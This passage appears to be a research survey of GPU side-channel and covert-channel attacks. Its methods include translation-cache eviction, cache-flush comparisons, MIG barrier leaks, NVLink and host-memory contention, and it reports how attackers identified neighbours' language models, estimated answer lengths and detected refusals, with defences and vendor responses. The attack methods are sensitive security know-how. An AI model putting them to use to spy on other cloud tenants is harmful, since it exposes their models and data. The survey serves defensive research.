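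Nazaraliyev and colleagues then ran two side-channel tests on the same four cards, without a cooperating sender. In the first, the attacker had to identify which of 20 benchmark and sample programs the victim was running, and F1 scores ranged from 88.6% to 95.4% across the cards. In the second, the attacker had to identify which of 40 characters the victim was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and F1 scores ranged from 94.3% to 98.3%. Every character had the same background, camera angle and resolution, which helps to show that the character itself affects memory traffic but leaves out most of what would vary in an artist's real work.

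Neither test attacked an AI service. One of the programs was a matrix multiplication, which neural networks perform constantly, but recognising it among unrelated programs is much easier than telling apart two models that both consist mainly of matrix multiplications.

*TEXAS*, a master's thesis by Motta, describes an attack that times two hardware paths, one that fetches image textures and another that copies data from GPU memory into a compute unit's local store, and gives both traces to one classifier. Motta tested it on an RTX 3050, an RTX 4070 and an RTX 5070, with 30 workloads in five categories: image-recognition networks, transformers (the design behind most language models), recurrent networks, image-generating diffusion models and cryptocurrency mining.

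The F1 score for naming the category was above 0.90 on all three cards. For naming the individual model, it ranged from 0.96 for models with distinctive designs down to 0.63 for models that resembled one another. An attacker could thus tell that a neighbour was running a transformer much more reliably than tell which one. The classifier also needed retraining for each card.

### Traces that outlast the victim's turn

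Virtual machines that share a GPU through vGPU usually take turns, so an attacker needs a signal that remains after the GPU switches between them. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang found one in the address-translation cache. They used an NVIDIA A10, a data-centre card that cloud companies commonly divide among virtual machines.

The A10's largest translation cache has 256 sections with room for eight entries each. After each of the victim's turns, the attacker counts how many of its own entries have disappeared from each section. The exact count matters because a turn lasts at least a millisecond, long enough for a graphics program to touch most of the sections, so knowing only whether a section had been used would reveal little. The attacker's own steps take only about a tenth of a millisecond and easily fit into its turn.

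vGPU also makes the victim easier to recognise. Operating systems can normally place a program at different memory addresses each time it runs, which would alter the pattern of missing entries. Under vGPU, Jin and colleagues found that each GPU program kept the same virtual addresses on every run, so its pattern stayed more consistent.

Their first victim was playing the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 in a cloud virtual machine and hiding behind an obstacle. The attacker joined the same game, moved around on the far side of the obstacle, and used a second virtual machine to check whether the movement changed the victim's GPU activity. The game does not draw players the victim cannot see, but the researchers suspect it still does a small calculation to decide whether to draw them. On each of four maps, the attacker checked six possible hiding places, and the change at the correct one was always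 at least five times as large as at any other. This shows the attack can work, but four trials are too few to establish a success rate.

In a second, larger test, the attacker tried to identify which of 100 websites the victim had opened in Microsoft's Edge browser, and was right 91% of the time. Jin and colleagues trained the classifier on traces from one virtual machine and tested it on traces from another. Accuracy was only slightly lower than the 92.3% from cross-validation within the first machine. It varied widely between sites. The attack recognised 44 sites in all 20 attempts, but two sites in only nine attempts each.

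The researchers did not measure how well the attack works with a third customer active, although three virtual machines of the size they used fit on one A10. They argue that GPUs in real clouds have little background activity because few customers share each one and many release their machines as soon as a job finishes. Traces they recorded on two public clouds support this for the times and places they sampled. An AI server that runs all day would create more background activity than a virtual desktop, and neither of their experiments involved an AI model.

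### Why coarser clocks are only a partial defence

If an attack depends on precise timing, an operator might stop it by giving programs only a coarse clock. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested a similar defense on a different signal, the amount of free GPU memory. Any program could query the GPU's driver for this amount, which changed as a browser loaded a page. When they limited how often a program could query the driver, the attacker still identified websites with about 40% precision. Rounding the reported amount to the nearest eight megabytes cut this to about 7%, and combining a query limit with four-megabyte rounding cut it to about 4%. Random guessing among the 50 websites would achieve 2%.

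Rounding worked well there because the attacker had no other way to obtain the number. A clock is easier to replace, since an attacker can build one by having part of a program count steadily while another part reads memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues therefore expect their attack to still work without the GPU's clock.

Zhang and colleagues designed a cache attack that measures no access times. It uses an instruction that deletes cached data without first saving it to memory. The attacker changes a value in the cache and lets the victim run. If the victim's data pushes the changed value out, the GPU saves the change to memory. The attacker then issues the delete instruction and reads the value again. The read returns the changed value if the victim's data had pushed it out, and the original value if the change was still in the cache when the attacker deleted it.

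A GPU's clock speed varies with its workload. On an RTX 3080 running at full speed, reading from the cache takes about 530 clock cycles. At roughly a quarter of that speed, a read that misses the cache takes about the same number, so an attacker who counts cycles could confuse the two. Comparing values avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on clock speed.

In a closed-world test with 50 websites, the attack's average accuracy ranged from 98.4% to 99.0% across three consumer cards. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on one computer was right 97.7% of the time on another with the same GPU model from a different brand. With week-old profiles, accuracy on the RTX 3080 fell to 82.4%, probably in part because the websites had changed.

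The attack could also recover what someone typed on an on-screen keyboard, because the GPU redraws the area around each key pressed. It identified 98.1% of letters on the RTX 3080 but only 67.7% on the RTX 4060, where the attacker could monitor just 12% of a much larger cache. Random guessing would be right 3.8% of the time. The test required the keyboard to occupy the same physical GPU memory as during profiling, which the researchers found likely only after the computer had been idle for a while.

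Coarsening the clock would therefore not affect this attack. Removing the delete instruction would address it more directly, but Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could evade a compiler ban by editing the compiled program. NVIDIA would have to disable the instruction in the GPU itself, and the researchers do not know whether a firmware update could do so.

Restricting clocks might do more against scheduling attacks. A counter that an attacker builds on the GPU stops whenever another program has its turn, so it cannot measure how long that turn lasted. Kim and colleagues instead used a timing function in NVIDIA's software that keeps running across turns, and blocking it or making it less precise would hinder their attack. They consider this a weak defence because turns would still vary in length and an attacker might find another way to time them.

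### Spotting an attacker or changing the scheduler

Operators could also try to detect attacks and intervene only when they find one, which would add less overhead than protecting every program all the time. Existing detectors monitor for unusual hardware activity, such as bursts of cache misses. The memory-refresh attack causes many cache misses, but the empty loop causes almost none, so Kim and colleagues expect these detectors to miss it. To catch it, a detector would have to check for other signs, such as a program that keeps launching the same tiny kernel.

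Jin and colleagues suggest that customers might detect attacks by periodically timing their own accesses to widely spaced addresses. These addresses should rarely be missing from the translation cache, so frequent misses would suggest that another program was filling it. The customer could then pause its work or move to another machine. These detection methods are proposals without measured false-alarm rates, and a harmless program that uses the GPU heavily might also look suspicious.

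Giving every program turns of the same length would remove the signal behind the scheduling attack. vGPU already offers this as an option. Jin and colleagues found that turn lengths varied widely under its default scheduling policy but hardly at all under the two policies that give each virtual machine a set share. Equal turns would not protect the translation cache. vGPU could clear that cache at the end of every turn, but each program would then have to rebuild its entries from much slower memory, hundreds of times a second.

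NVIDIA has not treated either attack as a fault to fix. It told Jin and colleagues that their finding was not a bug, but said newer GPUs would isolate translation caches better. It told Kim and colleagues that such leaks are hard to eliminate without a significant loss of performance, and recommended MIG or confidential computing for highly sensitive work, in effect advising customers with such work not to time-share a GPU with strangers.

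### How the tests compare

None of the studies in the table clearly attacked a trained model while it was answering requests. Fu and colleagues' experiment on an AI agent did, but without the batching or the other customers that a busy service would have.

| Study | GPU | Victim's workload | Candidates | Score | Noise test | AI inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | NVIDIA cards from 2018 or earlier | Neural-network training benchmark | Input layers of 64 to 65,536 neurons | F1 86.6% | None | No |
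| Kim and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti, 3080, 4090 | Training image-recognition models | 20 | F1 94.40% | F1 50.16% to 87.82%, on the RTX 4090 | No |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | RTX 3070 Ti, 3080, two 4060s | Benchmark programs; 3D characters | 20; 40 | F1 88.6% to 95.4%; 94.3% to 98.3% | None | No |
| Jin and colleagues | A10 | Websites; hiding places in a game | 100; 6 per map | 91% accuracy; right on 4 of 4 maps | No score, only sample traces from two clouds | No |
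| Zhang and colleagues | RTX 3060, 3080, 4060 | Websites | 50 | 98.4% to 99.0% accuracy | None | No |
| Motta | RTX 3050, 4070, 5070 | AI models and cryptocurrency mining | 5 categories; 30 workloads | F1 above 0.90; 0.63 to 0.96 | Unclear | Unclear |

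## Does dividing a GPU into hardware partitions stop the leak?

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, which the company recommended to Kim and colleagues for sensitive work, stops most of the attacks in the previous section because it gives each customer separate hardware. But researchers have found a timing signal that crosses between partitions on NVIDIA's Ampere data-centre GPUs, which date from 2020, and a different one on Ampere's successor, Hopper. The Hopper signal let an attacker tell which of 20 small language models another customer was running, at least when nobody else was using the GPU.

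### What MIG separates

According to NVIDIA's user guide, each MIG instance has its own ports onto the chip's internal network, banks of the second-level cache, memory controllers and address lines to the memory chips. In the guide, NVIDIA calls these "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system" and promises cloud companies that one client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". On its product page, NVIDIA describes the instances as "fully isolated".

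Gu and colleagues tested the cache on a Hopper H100 by filling every section of one instance's share with known data, running other work in a second instance, and checking whether any of the data was missing. Reads and writes in the second instance never pushed any of that data out. The one exception they found is that when a program ends its session on the GPU, the hardware empties the caches of all instances at once. Programs normally end a session only when they finish, so an attacker could learn little from this.

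All instances also share the PCIe link to the rest of the server, though that link isn't on NVIDIA's list. Earlier attacks timed congestion on it. According to Gu and colleagues, those attacks needed data to keep crossing the link, which happened when the victim was training a model or using one too big for its share of GPU memory. A model that fits in memory hardly uses the link during inference.

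### A shared translation cache on Ampere

Address-translation caches are also missing from NVIDIA's list. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) investigated whether MIG divides them. They edited the page table in GPU memory without updating the translation cache, so the two held different locations for the same piece of data. The location the GPU then read showed whether the old translation was still in the cache. This method is more reliable than timing, which could not always distinguish one level of the cache from another.

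The A30 and A100 have three levels of translation cache, and MIG does not divide the last one. When the researchers turned MIG on and repeated their measurements, that level had the same size and structure as before, and programs in different instances could still push out each other's entries.

They used this to build a covert channel. The last level has two halves, and the sender disturbed one half to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The receiver timed its own memory reads, which took about 50% longer when the translation they needed was gone. In the laboratory, the channel carried 31.47 kilobits per second on an A30 with 0.21% of the bits wrong, and about 18 kilobits per second with no errors.

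The researchers also tested the channel on a commercial service, Puzl Cloud. They registered several accounts and got three of them onto the same A100, two with a quarter of the GPU each and the third with half. The channel ran at almost the same speed as in the laboratory, even while the third account trained an image-recognition model. When the sender's own instance trained a model at the same time, the channel still carried 25.42 kilobits per second, with 0.47% errors. Few attacks in this field have worked on a real cloud machine, but all three tenants in this test belonged to the researchers, and the sender was cooperating.

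Once warmed up, a victim program that isn't cooperating almost never uses the last level, because the second level can hold translations for 64 gigabytes of memory and no MIG instance on these cards had more than 40. This keeps the covert channel free of noise but leaves an eavesdropper with little to observe.

Start-up is different because a program is using its memory for the first time. Zhang and colleagues recorded the first 30 seconds of training runs in six machine-learning frameworks, the software used to build and run models. With 100 recordings per framework, their classifier identified the right one every time in five-fold cross-validation. It also made no errors when the victim trained a different model or used a different data set from the one profiled. Few of the other attacks have passed a test of that kind. The researchers call the result preliminary, and it identifies only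 the framework, which is much less sensitive than the model or its data.

The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket, but they had heard nothing more when they published a year later. Their defence uses a spare MIG instance to monitor the last level and flood it with traffic when it detects unusual use. This disrupted the covert channel without slowing a neighbour's training run, which took about 79 minutes with or without the defence. The operator has to give up an instance it could otherwise rent out, and the constant monitoring uses extra power.

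Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA has since stated that Hopper mitigates the problem. They cite an NVIDIA white paper, Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023), which gives a high-level overview of the protections. They did not test Hopper's translation caches themselves.

### How a kernel launch crosses the partition

Gu and colleagues found their own signal with NVIDIA's profiler. In one instance of the H100, they ran a program that only counted and so should send almost no requests to the second-level cache. In another instance, they tried a range of activities to see whether any changed the profiler's readings for the counting program.

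When the second instance launched kernels, the number of cache requests that the profiler attributed to the counting program rose from about 2,000 to about 43,000. Copying, clearing or freeing memory also raised the number, but ordinary reads and writes did not change it.

Almost all of the extra requests were memory barriers. A memory barrier makes a program finish its earlier reads and writes before it starts later ones, which stops one part of a parallel program from reading data that another part hasn't finished writing. Gu and colleagues suspected that launching a kernel makes the GPU issue barriers, and that these take effect in every instance's share of the cache, even where they aren't needed.

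As a check, the second instance issued barriers directly. The count in the first instance rose when the barriers applied to the whole GPU or system, but not when they applied only to a small group of threads. This fits the paper's explanation well, although NVIDIA does not document what the hardware does internally.

The researchers then looked for a timing effect that an ordinary customer could measure. While the neighbour launched kernels continuously, the first instance's ordinary memory reads took 0.6% longer on average, but individual reads varied too much for an attacker to rely on them. A stricter kind of read, which the researchers believe enforces the order of memory operations, slowed by 0.7% and varied much less. It took close to 1,600 clock cycles, so the attacker had to detect a difference of about 11 cycles.

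The size of the slowdown depends on how often the victim launches kernels. In the profiler tests, changing the number of threads in each kernel did not affect the slowdown. The attacker therefore records the timing of the victim's launches, and can learn about a prompt or an answer only if its content changes that timing.

### Identifying the model

Gu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify a language model from this rhythm, using the closed-world test of 20 candidates described earlier. The average F1 score was 94.28%. It was slightly higher for models that only generate text (94.58%) than for those designed for tasks such as translation (93.71%).

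Some of the candidate models came from the same family, such as two sizes of GPT-Neo and two of Flan-T5, so the attacker could not have scored this well by recognising families alone.

All 20 models were small, with at most about three billion parameters, and the researchers compressed any that would not fit in the available memory. Larger models might be harder to identify because their kernels tend to run longer. This would space launches further apart and weaken the signal, as happens during prefill. A model that needs one or more whole GPUs leaves no room for an attacker in another MIG instance, so this attack cannot target it.

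### Measuring the length of an answer

Because prefill and decode look different in the traces, an attacker can time decode alone and use it to estimate the length of the answer. Gu and colleagues recorded GPT-Neo 1.3B producing answers of 30 to 100 tokens and worked out the distribution of decode times for each length. They set the boundary between adjacent lengths where their distributions crossed. An attacker using these boundaries could tell the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for random guessing among the 71 possible lengths.

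They do not mention testing the boundaries on separate recordings. If they calculated the accuracy from the same traces they used to draw the boundaries, the figure is somewhat too high. The bias may be small, since each boundary is a single number on a single scale.

Changes in the machine's speed could matter more. Answers of 30 to 32 tokens took about 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to decode, or a little under 60 milliseconds per token. At that pace, a 100-token answer would take nearly six seconds, and a 1% change in the victim's speed would shift the attacker's estimate by one token. Testing on another day or on a second H100 would show how often that happens. Even with errors of several tokens, an attacker could still distinguish a short reply from a long one.

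Prompt length was harder to measure because a few extra tokens barely change how long prefill takes. On GPT-Neo, the attacker could distinguish prompt lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, with just over 90% accuracy. On Llama-3.2 1B, prefill was so short that the researchers consider prompt length very difficult to infer.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the lengths of the prompt and the answer together could reveal the kind of task. Summarising a document, for example, takes a long prompt and produces a short answer. They cite earlier work for this idea and did not measure how often such a guess would be right.

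### Inputs that change the launch pattern

In some models, the input affects the amount of processing more directly. For example, one type of image-recognition network does extra processing for every object it finds. Gu and colleagues used 50 traffic-camera pictures to test whether an attacker could distinguish light traffic from heavy traffic, and reached an F1 score of 83%. The test was small and the distinction was coarse, but the result suggests that some information about an image's content can cross the partition.

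They also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to one of several specialised sub-networks. They chose 20 prompts of equal length that the model would route differently, trained a classifier on traces of those prompts, and scored an F1 of 99%. The attacker in this experiment could recognise prompts it had already recorded but could not read a new one. The researchers had also picked prompts that differed in routing, which is the property the attack measures.

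### One request at a time on a quiet GPU

Gu and colleagues assume a batch size of one, which they call a major limitation. This assumption matters most for the attack that infers answer lengths. When a server decodes several answers together, the signal drops each time one finishes, so an attacker can see the set of lengths but cannot reliably match each one to a prompt.

They defend the assumption by arguing that services with many users need more hardware than a MIG instance provides. NVIDIA's product page partly supports this with an example of seven instances that do low-throughput inference by day and merge into one for training at night. But newer GPUs allow much larger instances. A GB200 can be split into four instances of 46 gigabytes or two of 93, and either size has room for a small model and the KV caches of many users. A batch of one is a reasonable guess for someone running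 a personal assistant, but a poor one for a company serving customers from half a GPU.

In the main experiments, the attacker and victim were also the only ones using the GPU. Any other customer's kernel launches slow the attacker's reads just as the victim's do, and the attacker cannot tell whose launches they are. To measure the effect, Gu and colleagues recorded the peak capacity of their covert channel with one or two other workloads running. Without those workloads, it was 1.57 kilobits per second.

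| Other workloads | 1,000 launches per second | 2,000 launches per second | 3,000 launches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.30 kbit/s | 1.05 kbit/s | 0.97 kbit/s |
| Two | 0.93 kbit/s | 0.87 kbit/s | 0.77 kbit/s |

Background load reduced capacity by about half in the worst case but did not eliminate the signal. The researchers did not report the accuracy of model identification or length measurement under the same load, and it cannot be inferred from the table because a victim, unlike a cooperating sender, does not adapt to noise. Background load also reduced the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' scheduling attack, though that attack uses a different signal.

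The added load may also have been lighter than a real neighbour's. GPT-Neo 1.3B launches roughly 19,000 kernels per run. If a run took no more than three seconds, as in the identification test, that is more than 6,000 kernels per second, twice the highest rate in the table. Two customers running language models next to the victim could create considerably more noise than the experiment did.

### Which GPUs are affected

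Gu and colleagues repeated their experiments on three other data-centre GPUs. On the H200, another Hopper card, both the covert channel and the side-channel attacks worked. On the older A100 and A30, barriers still crossed between instances, but kernel launches did not trigger them. Two cooperating programs could still communicate by triggering barriers in other ways, but the attacks on language models failed.

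| GPU generation | Shared translation cache | Barriers cross between instances | Kernel launches trigger barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100, A30) | Yes, as Zhang and colleagues found | Yes | No |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Mitigated, according to NVIDIA | Yes | Yes |
| Blackwell | No published test found | NVIDIA claims stronger isolation | No published test found |

A customer moving from an A100 to an H100 would therefore escape one known leak and become exposed to another. The researchers tried driver versions released between August 2024 and July 2025 and got the same results with each.

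Other signals also cross MIG boundaries. The *PAGE404* attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues times the movement of data into GPU memory. Their paper cites *Migraine*, another 2026 attack on MIG, which exploits contention over page faults. These faults occur when a program needs data that is not currently in the memory it is using. A fix for barriers alone would probably leave both attacks working.

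### Decoys and longer kernels

Gu and colleagues propose two defences that customers could use without waiting for NVIDIA. One is to issue decoy barriers at random, so that the attacker cannot pick out the real launches. A customer could run the decoys in a second instance, but would have to pay to rent it. Running them inside the main program would avoid that cost but could slow the program badly, because barriers delay memory operations in their own instance far more than in others.

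The researchers did not measure how well decoys work, but the extra workloads in their load test were in effect decoys. That test suggests that a modest number would weaken the signal without removing it. Barriers that a program issues directly slowed a neighbour's ordinary reads by up to 3.2%, about five times as much as kernel launches did. Used as decoys, they might hide a victim's activity more completely, but they would also slow every other customer's work on the GPU.

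The second defence is to merge a model's many short kernels into fewer, longer ones, which leaves the attacker with fewer launches to time. Developers sometimes do this anyway to improve performance. But it takes a lot of engineering work, especially for programs that depend on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, which use short kernels that outsiders cannot rewrite. Merging kernels also might not hide the length of an answer if each token still needed at least one launch.

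### NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in June 2025 and agreed to delay publication until October. NVIDIA gave them no details of any planned fix for Hopper, but said that stronger MIG isolation in Blackwell, the next generation, makes the signal harder to distinguish from noise. An attacker may still be able to use a weaker signal by averaging many measurements if the victim repeats the same work often enough, so NVIDIA's claim needs to be tested on a Blackwell GPU.

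AMD's MI300X supports comparable partitioning. Gu and colleagues had no AMD card to test, but they informed AMD, which investigated internally. AMD told them it planned to advise customers to keep following established practices against side-channel attacks.

NVIDIA has also promoted MIG as a way to give several customers confidential computing on one GPU, which would protect each customer's data from the machine's operator. In a 2023 white paper, Nertney wrote that an operator could assign part of a GPU to a protected virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists only modes that assign whole GPUs. The features that NVIDIA lists in the release notes for its 580 series drivers are also whole-GPU modes.

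In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user reported being unable to enable MIG on a GPU once confidential computing was on. A reply, apparently from NVIDIA staff, confirmed that the combination was "not currently supported". In a second thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, another user asked for instructions, and the person who answered had not tried it.

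NVIDIA's product page describes MIG instances on Hopper and Blackwell as secured with confidential computing, but this may refer to what the hardware was designed to do rather than what the current software allows. Gu and colleagues could not test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not released a driver for it, and there appears to be no published test since. In the modes NVIDIA lists as supported, a customer who wants confidential computing gets the whole GPU, so no neighbour in another partition can time that customer's kernel launches.

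## Can a neighbour on a different GPU in the same server still observe the model?

A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't share it, but other customers may be using the other GPUs in the same server. In laboratory tests, a program on one GPU could distinguish a language model's long answers from its short ones while the model ran on another GPU, even though the two GPUs had no direct link. The attack works only if the victim keeps writing data to the server's main memory. It detected nothing when the researchers tried it on a standard serving program that stores its KV cache there.

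### What separate GPUs still share

Most of the attacks described so far depend on sharing a single GPU's compute units, caches or memory with the model, so they don't work from another GPU. However, two GPUs in the same server still share other parts of it.

NVLink may connect GPUs in the same server directly, and the GPUs may also share a route to host memory. A CPU has a fixed number of PCIe connections, so server makers often add a switch that lets several devices share one. *Invisible Probe* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2021) described timing attacks based on the resulting congestion.

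Giving each GPU its own PCIe connection avoids that congestion, but their traffic can still meet at the host memory controller. In one of the machines Song and colleagues used, the two GPUs had separate PCIe connections and IOMMUs and no NVLink. The main component they still shared was the memory controller.

Customers who run in containers also share the GPU driver. The MIG attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues relies partly on delays in that driver. They argue that on servers with several GH200s (NVIDIA modules that combine a CPU and a GPU), one customer's activity could cause similar delays for another, even if the two share no physical link.

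### Attacks on the links between GPUs

The earliest of these attacks, described in *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022), used NVLink to observe another GPU's cache. It ran on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs. A program on one of these GPUs can store data in the memory of another GPU linked to it. When the program reads that data back, the GPU that holds the memory caches it. An attacker can therefore fill part of the other GPU's cache with its own data, wait, and time its reads to find out how much of that data the victim has pushed out.

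As a covert channel, this carried 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% errors, more than a million times the rate Song and colleagues achieved through host memory. As a side channel, it identified which of six NVIDIA sample programs a victim was running in 99.91% of 7,200 test recordings. Dutta and colleagues also monitored a small neural network during training. Average cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons in the network's middle layer to 10,197 with 512, but Dutta and colleagues did not test how often an attacker would guess the layer's size correctly. They ran all of these experiments on an otherwise quiet machine.

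The attack works only if the attacker can place data on the victim's GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, notes that the H100's confidential-computing mode may prevent this. The attacker would also have more cache to monitor on the H100, whose second-level cache is more than ten times as large as the P100's four-megabyte one.

*NVBleed* describes attacks on the GPU links themselves, where one program's traffic can delay another's. Two cooperating programs used these delays to exchange 70.59 kilobits per second, with 4.78% errors. To identify applications, the researchers instead read the link's performance counters, which an operator can restrict access to.

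*NVBleed* reports a test on Google's public cloud in which an attacker in one virtual machine identified which 3D character a victim in another was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%. Clouds commonly use virtual machines to keep customers apart, so this test is closer to a real attack than one inside a single virtual machine. It did not involve a language model, though. A model that fits on one GPU has little reason to send data over NVLink. A model spread over several GPUs uses the links constantly, but those GPUs normally all belong to the same customer.

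Operators can also restrict the links between GPUs. According to NVIDIA's guide for operators (2019, since updated), when GPUs in an H100 or B200 server are assigned directly to virtual machines, a virtual machine with one GPU gets none of that GPU's 18 links, and the operator's software has to disable them. In NVIDIA's recommended arrangement, a trusted virtual machine controls the switches between the GPUs and decides which GPUs may exchange data. Customers then cannot read each other's GPU memory, which would stop the attack by Dutta and colleagues. They still share the switches, so it would be useful to test whether one customer's traffic there delays another's.

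When Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported their own attack, NVIDIA replied that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers objected that their attack doesn't need a shared link. NVIDIA's reply fits the guide's recommendations, but the result from Google's cloud suggests that separate virtual machines have not always been enough.

### How writing to host memory slows a neighbour's reads

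The attack by Song and colleagues needs no direct link between the GPUs. The attacker reserves some host memory, has its own GPU read it repeatedly, and times the reads. The reads take longer when the victim's GPU is writing to host memory, because both GPUs' requests go through the same memory controller.

The victim's IOMMU adds to the queue. It translates the address of every write and keeps recent translations in a small cache. If the victim writes to only a few pages (fixed-size blocks of memory), the cache can hold all the translations. If the writes cover many pages, the IOMMU must keep looking up translations in tables that are also in host memory, and those lookups compete with the attacker's reads.

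The attacker's delay therefore depends on how many different pages the victim writes to, as well as how much data it writes. Song and colleagues kept a test program writing at four gigabytes per second and changed only the size of the region it wrote to. A small region barely changed the attacker's read time, while a large one added about 80 nanoseconds. The delay grew with the region's size up to about 25 megabytes and then levelled off. Writing faster increased the delay only if the region was large enough.

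Reading from host memory had almost no effect, whatever the size of the region. But the language models in these tests, which kept some of their data in host memory (a practice called offloading), mostly read from it. On one machine, the victim read about eight gigabytes per second, mainly model weights, and wrote only about one, made up of intermediate results and keys and values. The attacker's reads, which normally took 872 nanoseconds, took about six nanoseconds longer, and the researchers attribute this signal to the victim's writes.

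### Testing whether the IOMMU is responsible

Song and colleagues restarted the experiment with address translation disabled, then enabled it again. They ran 15 trials per condition in each state and measured how well the attacker could distinguish a victim writing to many pages from an idle one.

| Address translation | AUC | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| On (two runs) | 0.87 to 1.00 | 70 to 79 ns |
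| Off | 0.57 | −0.5 ns |
| On again (the later of the two runs) | 1.00 | 70 ns |

The two GPUs had separate IOMMUs, each with its own translation cache, so the attacker could not have been detecting evictions from a shared one. In another test, a program on the CPU produced the same kind of delay once its data no longer fitted in the CPU's 82.5-megabyte cache. This suggests the delay arises in host memory, not inside a GPU.

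The results show that the signal depended on address translation on this machine. The more specific explanation, that table lookups cause the delay, is an inference, because disabling the IOMMU also changes other aspects of how a GPU reaches memory and the researchers could not observe the lookups directly. They could run this test on only one of their three machines because they did not administer the other two.

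### From a synthetic victim to a real model

The attack scored a perfect AUC of 1.000 in its easiest test. The victim was a simple program that wrote a fixed pattern to memory, and the researchers knew exactly when it was active. They repeated the test five times with the same result. The score was also 1.000 when the attacker ran inside a container, and 0.955 when it ran under a separate user account on another machine. Song and colleagues do not list virtual machines among the boundaries they tested. A virtual machine doesn't normally get its own memory controller, so the signal may cross that boundary too, but that needs testing.

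A real language model was harder to detect. On the same two-GPU workstation, the attacker could distinguish periods when the model was generating text from idle periods with an AUC of 0.888, but the six-nanosecond delay was too small to reveal how many tokens the model had produced.

The signal was much stronger on a server with two CPUs, where the researchers tried to infer answer lengths. They fixed the length of each answer in advance, recorded one run of the victim to learn how duration relates to length, then restarted the victim and tested the attack. When the attacker could separate one request from the next, the rank correlation between estimated and true length was 0.95 to 0.998 for three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, 0.997 for Mistral-7B and 0.959 for Llama-3.1-8B. Rank correlation measures only how well the estimates preserve the order of the true lengths,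 not how many tokens they are off by.

In a more realistic version, the model decided when to stop, up to a limit of 256 tokens, and the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. Much of that drop may come from the limit, because about two thirds of the answers reached it and so had the same true length. Any small random differences in the attacker's estimates for those answers count as ranking errors. An attacker who made no other mistakes would still score only about 0.84. The test therefore doesn't show that answers are much harder to measure when the model ends them naturally, but it also included few such answers.

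All of these correlations exclude runs in which the attacker failed to separate the requests. Song and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the attacker matched fewer than half of the requests or detected more than twice as many as there were. By that standard, the attack succeeded in six of the nine runs mentioned earlier, but nine runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Some runs failed because the attacker's normal read time drifted, and others because the attacker mistook parts of one answer for several requests.

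### Detecting refusals

The researchers used the same durations to guess whether the model had refused a request. Results varied widely between models and between runs of the same model.

| Model | Runs | Balanced accuracy or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 0.955, on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.65 and 0.82; the attacker could not separate the requests in the third run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | Chance in one run; the attacker could not separate the requests in the other two |
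| Mistral-7B | 3 | No signal, because the model answered prohibited requests at full length |

The most surprising result is for Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than its refusals. The attacker still did no better than chance, even in the run where it separated the requests, so a large time difference was evidently not enough for the attack to work. The best score, 0.955, came from a single run on the smallest model, so it is a poor guide to how the attack would do on other models.

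### What the victim has to be doing

The attack on answer lengths works only if requests arrive one at a time with pauses between them. It was reliable when the pauses lasted at least a couple of seconds, but at one second or less, consecutive answers merged into one long signal. When the model worked on two requests at once, the attacker detected only two periods of activity across 60 requests. Batching requests would usually hide individual answers from this version of the attack.

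The model must also write to host memory for long enough to leave a signal. This can happen when a model is too large for the GPU and the user offloads part of it to host memory. Song and colleagues got a correlation of 0.996 on a 14-billion-parameter model offloaded this way with SGLang, a serving program. But offloading is slow. One SGLang victim produced about three tokens per second, which might suit a hobbyist or an overnight job but would frustrate most users of a commercial chatbot. Offloading also doesn't guarantee a leak. A seven-billion-parameter model that took about 1.3 seconds per token spread its writes so thinly that the attacker's AUC was only 0.53.

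Host memory also has to be under load before the effect on the attacker's reads is large enough to measure. An attacker can create this load itself, which on an otherwise idle machine raised the number of active periods it detected from none of 30 to all 30. An operator could notice the resources this load uses. The timing program alone would be harder to spot, because the victim generated text at the same speed whether or not the program was running.

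Finally, the timing may not tell an attacker more than a much simpler measurement. Song and colleagues tried to use the attack to sort answers into short, medium and long, and compared it with a rough measure of how active the victim was. The two did about equally well on most models, and the attack was better only on Llama, so it didn't meet the standard the researchers had set in advance for beating the simpler measure. If an operator already lets customers see how busy each GPU is, they could still estimate the length of a neighbour's answers even if the operator closed the timing channel.

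### A production serving program gave no signal

Song and colleagues also attacked vLLM running with LMCache, an add-on that moves the KV cache to host memory. They tried four ways of making this setup leak information while it served a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Setup | AUC for detecting activity |
|---|---|
| Mostly reusing stored text | 0.497 |
| Storing new text for every request | 0.495 |
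| Serving 48 requests at once | 0.495 |
| Limiting the store to 256 mebibytes, so that it had to keep replacing data | 0.496 |

Every score was almost exactly the same as random guessing. The attacker also scored close to chance, at 0.522, when trying to tell whether the server had reused stored text. The server's writes peaked at 8.47 gigabytes per second with 48 simultaneous requests, so a high peak rate was not enough to create a signal.

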